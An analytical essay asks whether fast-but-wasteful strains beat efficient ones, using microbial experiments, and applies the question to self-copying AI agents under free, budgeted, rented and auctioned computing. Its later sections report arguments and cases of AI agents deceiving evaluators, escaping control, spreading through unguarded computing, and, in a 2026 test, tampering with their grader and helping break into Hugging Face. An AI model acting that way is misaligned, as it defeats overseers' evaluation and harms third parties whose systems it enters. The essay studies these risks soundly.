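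How well a mutant survived starvation also depended on how long the starvation lasted. Tarkington and colleagues found that mutants that did well in the first two days without food tended to do badly later. All 77 of the *SMF2* mutants did better than their ancestor early in starvation, and all but one did worse late. Yeast that is well prepared for a two-day gap in food may therefore do badly in an eight-day one.

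The researchers inferred performance late in starvation by subtracting results for shorter rounds from results for longer ones. This is a reasonable estimate, but a longer gap also changes the state in which cells restart growth, so some of the difference may come from the next round. The experiment also can't show whether starvation reduces wasteful fermentation, because yeast can't ferment glycerol or ethanol.

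Starvation can even favour growth. When *E. coli* starves for a long time, mutants that feed better on dead cells often appear, and they can take over the culture. Tarkington and colleagues note that such mutants are much rarer in yeast.

Scarcity can also favour hardier cells. Pekkonen, Korhonen and Laakso report in *Increased survival during famine improves fitness of bacteria in a pulsed-resource environment* that surviving famine better makes bacteria more successful when food comes in pulses. Suppose one strain multiplies 100-fold during each feast and 10% of its cells survive the famine, while another multiplies 50-fold and 40% of its cells survive. Over a full cycle, the first grows tenfold and the second twentyfold. The slower strain wins, though its yield could be higher or lower than its rival's.

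*E. coli* has a well-understood conflict of this kind. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* describes a protein, RpoS, that switches on several hundred genes that protect the cell from heat, acid and other stresses. RpoS competes with another protein for the enzyme that reads genes. When RpoS binds more of this enzyme, the cell reads fewer of the genes it needs for growth and handles most foods less well. Natural strains of *E. coli* differ in how much RpoS they make. A strain with a lot of it grows slowly because it is protecting itself, not because it uses food efficiently.

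### Fast and slow growers in nature

If scarcity favoured efficiency outside the laboratory, slow, efficient species should be common in poor habitats and fast, wasteful ones in rich habitats. Researchers can't easily measure how fast microbes grow in the wild, so they often use the number of ribosomal RNA gene copies in a species' genome as a marker of growth rate. *Multiple Ribosomal RNA Operons in Bacteria* reports that bacteria usually have 1 to 15 copies, and that over 80% of sequenced bacterial genomes have more than one.

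The number of ribosomal RNA operon copies does seem to go with both fast growth and inefficiency. Roller and colleagues (2016) found that across species, maximum growth rate doubles with each doubling of copy number, and that species with more copies use carbon less efficiently. *Comparative Genomics Reveal a Flagellar System, a Type VI Secretion System* summarizes the result. Bacteria from stable waters with few nutrients tend to have few copies and small genomes, according to *Engineered ribosomal RNA operon copy-number variants of E. coli*. These findings fit the idea that poor habitats contain slow, efficient species.

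But copy number may reflect how often a habitat changes as much as how poor it is. To test its effect within one species, researchers built strains of *E. coli* with five to ten copies and grew them in competition with the normal strain, which has seven. *Trade-offs between gene expression, growth and phenotypic diversity in microbial populations* reports that strains with five or six copies won in a stable culture with few nutrients, while those with seven or eight did best in a rich medium with changing conditions. Spare copies burden a cell in stable conditions, but they may let it make ribosomes quickly when food arrives. The researchers who built the strains write that existing data do not settle whether selection on copy number favours fast growth, quick adjustment or economical use of nutrients.

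Shared ancestry can also create misleading correlations. Velicer notes that across thousands of species of warm-blooded land animals, those with hair nearly always bear live young and those with feathers lay eggs, but each combination may have arisen only once, so the species are not independent cases. Velicer compared seven natural strains of bacteria and found that those that grew faster on plentiful succinate also grew faster on scarce succinate. This was the opposite of the expected trade-off, but the correlation was no longer significant after allowing for how closely the strains were related. A correlation between slow growth and efficiency across species also needs to be checked for the effect of shared ancestry.

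Even a sound correlation would not explain why slow growers persist in poor habitats. They may be better at taking up dilute food. Litchman and colleagues found that among phytoplankton, the drifting microbes that photosynthesize in lakes and seas, smaller cells tend to compete better for both nitrate and phosphate. A second comparison looked at three traits other than efficiency in turning food into biomass: taking up scarce phosphorus, growing fast on plentiful phosphorus and storing phosphorus. Species that were good at one of these tended to be worse at the other two.

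Slow growers may also lose fewer cells to viruses. Some viruses enter bacteria through the openings that cells use to take in nutrients, so a cell with more of these openings may be easier to infect. Deaths raise R* in the same way as outflow. Suppose strains F and E again have equal K values of 1 and an outflow of 0.2 per hour. If viruses also kill F at 0.06 per hour but do not affect E, F's R* rises from 0.25 to 0.35. E's stays at 0.33, so E now wins. E would win even if its yield were no higher than F's, so a biologist who found E thriving in a poor lake could be wrong to credit its high yield.

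Temperature is another possible cause. Androsiuk and Tal (2026), in *Rethinking the plasmid paradox*, cite evidence that warmer water can favour slower-growing marine bacteria. They also point out that if growth rate alone decided success, *Vibrio natriegens*, one of the fastest-growing bacteria known, would dominate microbial communities widely, which it does not. This is a good argument that success depends on more than growth rate, but it doesn't show that the other factor is efficiency.

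Different kinds of microbe may also rarely meet. Spor and colleagues suggest that "ant" and "grasshopper" yeasts seldom compete directly because they live in different niches. If so, the kind found in a habitat may never have had to displace the other.

In very poor habitats, upkeep takes most of the food, so differences in yield like the one between F and E may almost disappear. Suppose both strains use 0.1 units of food per hour on upkeep for each unit of biomass and grow at 0.01 per hour, doubling about every three days. F then makes 0.091 units of biomass per unit of food and E makes 0.094, a difference of about 3% instead of 50%. Halving F's upkeep would raise its yield to 0.17, a far larger gain than E gets from converting food into biomass more efficiently.

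## Do these experiments overstate how much copying speed would matter among AI agents?

These experiments probably overstate how much copying speed would matter wherever someone pays for the computing that AI agents use. In a shared flask, strain F beats strain E because E loses as much as F does from the food that F wastes. An AI agent's owner, however, usually pays for the computing it wastes and can switch to a cheaper agent. Copying speed would matter much more if agents could spread through computing that nobody guards or charges for.

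### What the argument says about speed

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection will act on AI agents, but its argument doesn't require fast, wasteful agents to beat slower, efficient ones. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet three conditions for selection: agents differ from each other, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. The paper's main point about speed is that this process could work quickly, because many AI generations might fit into minutes, while a human generation takes decades. An agent could also change its own code thousands of times an hour. Hendrycks lists efficiency, accuracy and simplicity among the traits that would help an agent spread, along with deception and the ability to copy itself onto other computers.

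The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives copying speed a larger role in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He considers AIs and "uploads" (computer models of particular human brains), which could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double in days or less. No economy grows that fast, so the copies would soon have barely enough income to keep running. From then on, Bostrom expects the more productive agents to displace the rest. If there were room for a thousand times as many agents as exist today, they would fill it in ten days at one doubling a day, or in ten hours at one doubling an hour, and in both cases most of the competition would happen after the room had run out.

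Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argues that copying too eagerly is a mistake. Uploads could multiply only as fast as factories built hardware for them and someone paid for it. Those who "go wild in copying" would be more numerous for a while but would later fall behind in both wealth and numbers. Hanson expects selection to favour lineages that get the highest long-term return on their investments, whether in copies, skills or rest.

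The claim that the fastest copier wins is therefore stronger than the arguments in these three works. Hanson comes closest to it in a later paper about colonizing space, where nobody owns the territory ahead.

### Copying a file and running it

For AI agents, growth rate can mean the number of copies made or tasks finished per hour, and yield can mean the useful work an agent does per unit of computing. A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes copying that file as exact and needing few resources. But a copy can do work only while it is running, which takes processors, memory and electricity.

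*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an AI population by counting "instances", each a fixed amount of computing, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A population counted this way can't outgrow the available hardware, however quickly anyone can copy files.

Lo and Zhao mention that in September 2026, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Suppose the run lasted 88 hours. If it had started with one agent that copied itself, and the population had doubled every hour, there would have been more than 10,000 agents within 14 hours and about 3 × 10²⁶ by the end. But OpenAI decided how many agents to run, so the number reflects how much computing the company gave the problem, not how fast the agents could copy themselves.

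Exact copying also produces no new variants for selection to act on. Hintze points out that a model that copies its own weights replicates but doesn't evolve. A model can produce a different "child" by writing text to train it on, but this takes billions of tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) and days of processor time, even for one of the smallest available language models. The child also learns only part of what its parent knows. Lo and Zhao put an AI generation at three months to a year, the time a developer takes to train and release a new version. These generations are far longer than the minutes in Hendrycks's scenario.

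Two things weaken this point. Existing types can still compete when copying is perfect, just as F displaces E without any mutation. People can also easily vary an agent by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights.

### When nobody pays

The effect of copying speed depends on how agents get their computing. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What decides the winner | Closest case in microbes |
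|---|---|---|
| Free computing that any agent can use | Speed, while much of it is still empty | Shared flask |
| A fixed budget for each owner | Work per unit of computing | Private droplets |
| Renting at a set price | Profit per agent or per dollar, depending on what is scarce | No close match |
| Auction of a fixed supply | Work per unit of computing | Chemostat, loosely |

In a hypothetical example, two agents do equally good work, and one unit of computing is a fixed amount of hardware running for an hour.

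| | Fast agent | Efficient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | 10 | 6 |
| Units of computing used per hour | 8 | 3 |
| Tasks per unit | 1.25 | 2 |

Suppose 8,000 units stand idle and unguarded, and each agent starts a new copy of itself after every ten tasks. The fast agents double every hour and the efficient ones every 100 minutes. Starting from one of each, they fill the pool in about ten hours. By then there are about 977 fast agents and 62 efficient ones, and the fast agents hold 98% of the units. Together they do about 10,100 tasks an hour, while a pool filled with only efficient agents would do 16,000. This matches the result from the shared flask, where the microbes competed for sugar instead of processors.

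What happens next can be different for agents, because a processor becomes free again when an agent stops, whereas sugar is gone once a cell burns it. Suppose the pool consists of separate machines with 8 units each, and agents occasionally crash. When a fast agent crashes, another fast agent will usually claim the empty machine. But if an efficient agent claims it first, 5 units stay free, which is too little for a fast agent but enough for a second efficient one. Fast agents can then retake the machine only if both efficient agents are gone at the same moment. If crashes are rare and replacements arrive quickly, the efficient agents slowly take over. Similarly, in a chemostat, the strain that can live on the least food displaces the others.

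Fast-copying agents would keep winning if someone cleared the machines every day and restarted the population from a small sample, as serial transfer does with microbes. Each restart would leave much of the computing capacity unused, and fast copying is an advantage mainly under that condition.

Simulations with plentiful resources have the same limitation. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation with abundant resources, in which the number of agents grew exponentially over 200 steps and few died. Some agents reproduced as soon as they could, while others saved resources first. Because so few died, the simulation barely tested either strategy, and it doesn't show which would do better in a crowded world.

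Running a large model also takes enough computing to attract attention. Hintze argues that this would make the secret spread of a current model easy to detect, although better hardware and software could change that.

### When each owner has a fixed budget

Now suppose each owner has 24 units that nobody else can use, much as a founder cell in a droplet has its own food. One owner can run three fast agents, which together do 30 tasks an hour, and another can run eight efficient agents, which together do 48. At the copying speeds above, the fast agents reach their full number in less than two hours and the efficient ones in five. After that, the owner of the efficient agents gets 60% more work done every hour, which soon makes up for the delay of a few hours.

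Efficient agents become more common only if getting more work done brings a larger share of the next round, just as droplets with more cells contribute more when experimenters pool them. This could happen if an owner who gets more done receives a bigger budget, or if other owners copy the successful agent. If every owner receives the same 24 units next year and keeps the same agents, both types survive indefinitely.

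*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their own successors. A program's fitness in this model is the amount of computing that people give to its descendants. People may base that amount on how well the program does its assigned work or on their own judgement of it, so copying speed need not affect their decision.

Harris also shows that a program's immediate success can be a poor guide to its long-run success, which depends on how well its descendants design their own successors. For example, suppose the computing given to program A's line triples in the first generation and then grows by 20% per generation, while the computing given to program B's line grows by 50% every generation. B's line overtakes A's in the fifth generation and stays ahead.

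Some designers already select for efficiency directly. *Lark* (2025) describes a system that evolves strategies for language-model agents and lowers a strategy's score if it uses more tokens than a set target:

adjusted score = original score × (1 − λ × excess tokens / target tokens)

The designers choose λ, which sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.5, a strategy that uses twice the target loses half its score. A strategy within the target loses nothing, so the rule doesn't reward making it any briefer.

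### Renting and bidding

Owners who rent computing pay for whatever their agents waste. If they can rent as much as they like at $1 a unit, the fast agent costs $8 an hour to run and the efficient one costs $3. The profit from each agent depends on what customers pay for a task.

| Payment per task | Fast agent's hourly profit | Efficient agent's hourly profit | Fast agent's profit per $1 of rent | Efficient agent's profit per $1 of rent |
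|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $12.00 | $9.00 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| $1.25 | $4.50 | $4.50 | $0.56 | $1.50 |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| $0.80 | $0 | $1.80 | $0 | $0.60 |
| $0.50 | −$3.00 | $0 | −$0.38 | $0 |

The fast agent makes more profit per hour at $2 a task, but the efficient one does at $1. Hourly profit is the right measure if something limits the number of agents an owner can run, such as a shortage of people to supervise them. If money is the limit, profit per dollar matters more, and the efficient agent makes more per dollar at every price in the table. At $2 a task, an owner with $24 an hour for computing could run three fast agents for an hourly profit of $36, or eight efficient agents for $72. This fits Hanson's argument that selection among copies would favour the best return on investment.

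A fixed cost per copy favors the fast agent. Suppose each agent also needs $4.50 an hour of human supervision. The fast agent now costs $12.50 for ten tasks and the efficient one $7.50 for six, so both cost $1.25 per task. If supervision costs more than $4.50 an hour, the fast agent is cheaper per task because it spreads that cost over more tasks. Maintenance has a similar effect in microbes. When a cell uses most of its food to stay alive, faster growth improves its yield.

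High payments are also unlikely to last if anyone can copy a profitable agent, because the copies would compete for customers and push the price down. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a copied mind would fall to the cost of renting and running its hardware, plus a share of the training cost and any extra payment needed to keep two productive minds competing for the job. Without those extras, the price in this example would fall towards 50 cents a task. The fast agent loses money below 80 cents, so its lead at $2 would be temporary.

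The efficient agent's advantage is clearest when the supply of computing is fixed and owners bid for it. At $2 a task, a fast agent earns $2.50 from each unit of computing and an efficient one earns $4. Once bids pass $2.50 a unit, owners of fast agents can't cover their costs.

| Price per unit of computing | Fast agent's hourly profit | Efficient agent's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $12.00 | $9.00 |
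| $1.60 | $7.20 | $7.20 |
| $2.50 | $0 | $4.50 |
| $3.00 | −$4.00 | $3.00 |
| $4.00 | −$12.00 | $0 |

As in a chemostat, the winner of the auction can carry on when conditions become too harsh for its rivals. But yield helps a microbe only indirectly in a chemostat. In the auction, the highest bid an agent can afford is the number of tasks it completes per unit times the payment per task, so the agent with the higher yield wins if customers pay both the same.

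The supply of computing can grow over a few years, so a strictly fixed supply is an extreme case. A fixed supply may be more realistic in the long run. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that the lasting limits on an economy full of AI workers are likely to be resources that investment can't expand, such as land and energy.

### An experiment with a price on tokens

No experiment seems to have set a fast, wasteful AI agent against a slower, efficient one. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, for example (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of simulated money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent ran out of money, a new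 one replaced it, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free. In the other, each token cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free. A third group had no prices. The researchers replaced two of its agents at random every round to see how the rewording alone would change the instructions. They ran each version ten times.

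| | Accuracy in first round | Accuracy in last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 | 2.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 | 0.6 |
| No prices | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 | 1.7 |

The last column divides average accuracy by average token use. This ratio started at about 1.2 in all three groups. Charging for tokens therefore halved the useful work that agents did per unit of computing. The agents used fewer tokens, but their accuracy fell by a larger proportion. By the end, their instructions included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

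The payment rule explains this result. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used 160 lost 60 a round and lasted until the seventeenth. Customers paid for wrong answers too, so the agent lost no income by working less carefully. My invented agents avoid this problem only because they do equally good work.

The higher yield in the market with fines is weaker evidence. The group without prices moved in the same direction, though not by a statistically significant amount, so part of the gain may have come from how the model reworded instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market with both fines and token charges. If both had applied at the end, the average agent from the market with fines would have lost about 373 units a round, and the average agent from the market with token charges about 510. That suggests accurate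 agents would have lasted longer, but the agents might have evolved differently under both prices.

Copying faster could not give agents an advantage in this experiment, because every agent got one problem per round, the population stayed at 20, and new copies appeared only when an agent went bankrupt. Still, the result shows selection acting on the cost of computing when agents have to pay for it. In 8 of the 10 runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened without charges.

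Programs can also evolve restraint when their ability to copy themselves depends on doing useful work. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) reports on self-replicating programs that use limited energy to compute and reproduce, and gain energy by solving tasks together. They settled on strategies that did not destroy other programs, though this result concerns cooperation more than efficiency.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) argues that token costs and delays both put pressure on agent design, and that agents that need fewer tokens for a task will be more widely used. Because delays matter too, customers may pay for speed as well as for lower token use.

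### When speed still wins

The argument that speed matters is strongest where agents can claim resources by arriving first. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists spreading between stars. Each colony grows, then launches "seeds" towards new stars. Nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so the first seed to arrive gets the resources. Hanson argues that after enough generations, the colonists at the front will be those that can sustain the highest average speed.

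That average includes the time a colony spends growing:

average speed = distance between stops / (time at each stop + travel time)

A colony that leaves too early can't make enough seeds to replace itself, because many seeds die on the way. Suppose stars are 10 light-years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. One type of colony stays 5 years and launches 100 seeds. Another stays 20 years and launches 1,000. If one seed in a hundred survives, a colony of the first type founds one new colony on average, and a colony of the second type founds ten. But the first type advances at 40% of the speed of light and the second at 25%.

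The first type stays in front although its numbers there don't grow at all. So even on this frontier, the winner is the lineage that can move on fastest without dying out, not the one that multiplies fastest. Growth matters because it supplies the seeds. Similarly, the speed at which the edge of a microbial colony expands depends on both growth rate and how quickly the cells wander.

Colonists at the front also leave a lot behind, because they use resources that support rapid growth and skip those whose benefits come slowly. Hanson compares them to a fire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Slower waves may follow and use what remains. A second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would have reached about half the volume of space.

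Researchers disagree about how far this argument goes. *Space races*, a response to Hanson's paper, notes that colonists who travel very far in each step would go through few generations, so selection would have less time to act. Hanson (2008) says the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Colonists who could agree on rules for the frontier and enforce them would not have to race.

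Most computing on Earth has owners, so unclaimed stars are a poor analogy for it. Rapid growth in the supply doesn't change this much. In an article quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson suggested that a new economic transition could cut the world economy's doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. But if agents can double in a day, they would still fill new hardware faster than factories could build it, so computing would stay scarce and owners could still charge for it.

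Early arrival can also matter on Earth, where a company with fast agents might win customers, sites for data centres or long contracts for electricity before its rivals do. But a company that wins a resource doesn't have to run fast agents on it. In the auction example, a unit of computing is worth $2.50 to the owner of a fast agent and $4 to the owner of an efficient one. If the first owner already holds the unit, both gain if the second rents it for $3. The first owner could also install the efficient agent. Strain F can't sell sugar to E or replace its own genes. A race for resources can therefore make the owner of a fast agent rich without keeping that agent in use, unless the agent itself controls the resources and resists the change.

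Some customers will also pay more for speed. The fast agent finishes a task in 6 minutes and the efficient one takes 10, so only the fast agent can meet an 8-minute deadline. This advantage mostly disappears when a job can be split into independent parts. Two efficient agents working in parallel finish 12 tasks an hour on 6 units, so they do more work than one fast agent and use fewer units.

Finally, an agent might be both faster and more economical. A new agent that did 12 tasks an hour on 3 units would beat both of the others under all four arrangements. Microbes far below their limit can also improve in growth rate and yield at once. I assumed a conflict between speed and economy in my example, but real agents may have room to improve in both, so a faster agent could take over a market for reasons other than its speed.

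### What owners choose

Selection for efficiency wouldn't necessarily produce safe agents. Bostrom fears that the most productive agents would have lives that contain nothing we value, for example because they aren't conscious or only work. Giving less weight to copying speed doesn't address that worry. Hendrycks argues that an agent willing to break rules when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks them, so it may get more done for the same money.

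Owners can refuse to run such agents only if they can recognize them. In Harris's model, selection favours both real ability and deception if deceiving human evaluators increases the computing that a program's descendants receive. Harris suggests that objective tests of performance would reduce this risk, but the choice of test matters greatly. The token count in Pilgrim's experiment was objective and still favoured agents that got nine out of ten answers wrong.

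Lo and Zhao's model shows how owners' choices could make the fastest copiers lose. Some AI instances spend part of their resources on helping people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, while others spend everything on making more instances. From time to time, a failure hits every instance in a lineage, for example because of a flaw in the weights they share. People can then restore the instances that have helped them.

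Suppose a failure happens in one cycle out of ten, and an instance that helps makes 20% fewer copies than it otherwise could. If people recognize helpful instances perfectly and a lineage can't restore itself, the lineage that does best in the model is one in which half the instances help (0.1 / 0.2). In normal cycles it multiplies 10% more slowly than a lineage that never helps, which dies out at the first failure.

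This protection depends on how well people judge instances and how much the AI needs people. With the same numbers, selection favours any helping only if people judge instances correctly more than about 74% of the time. Even with perfect judgement, helping disappears once a lineage's ability to restore itself exceeds about 56% of what people can provide. Harsh penalties don't reliably solve the problem, because in the model they can favour instances that merely appear helpful or that escape control.

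Lo and Zhao cite a case in which owners' control failed. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that can break into other companies' systems might also be able to run copies there without paying, which would make copying speed matter much more.
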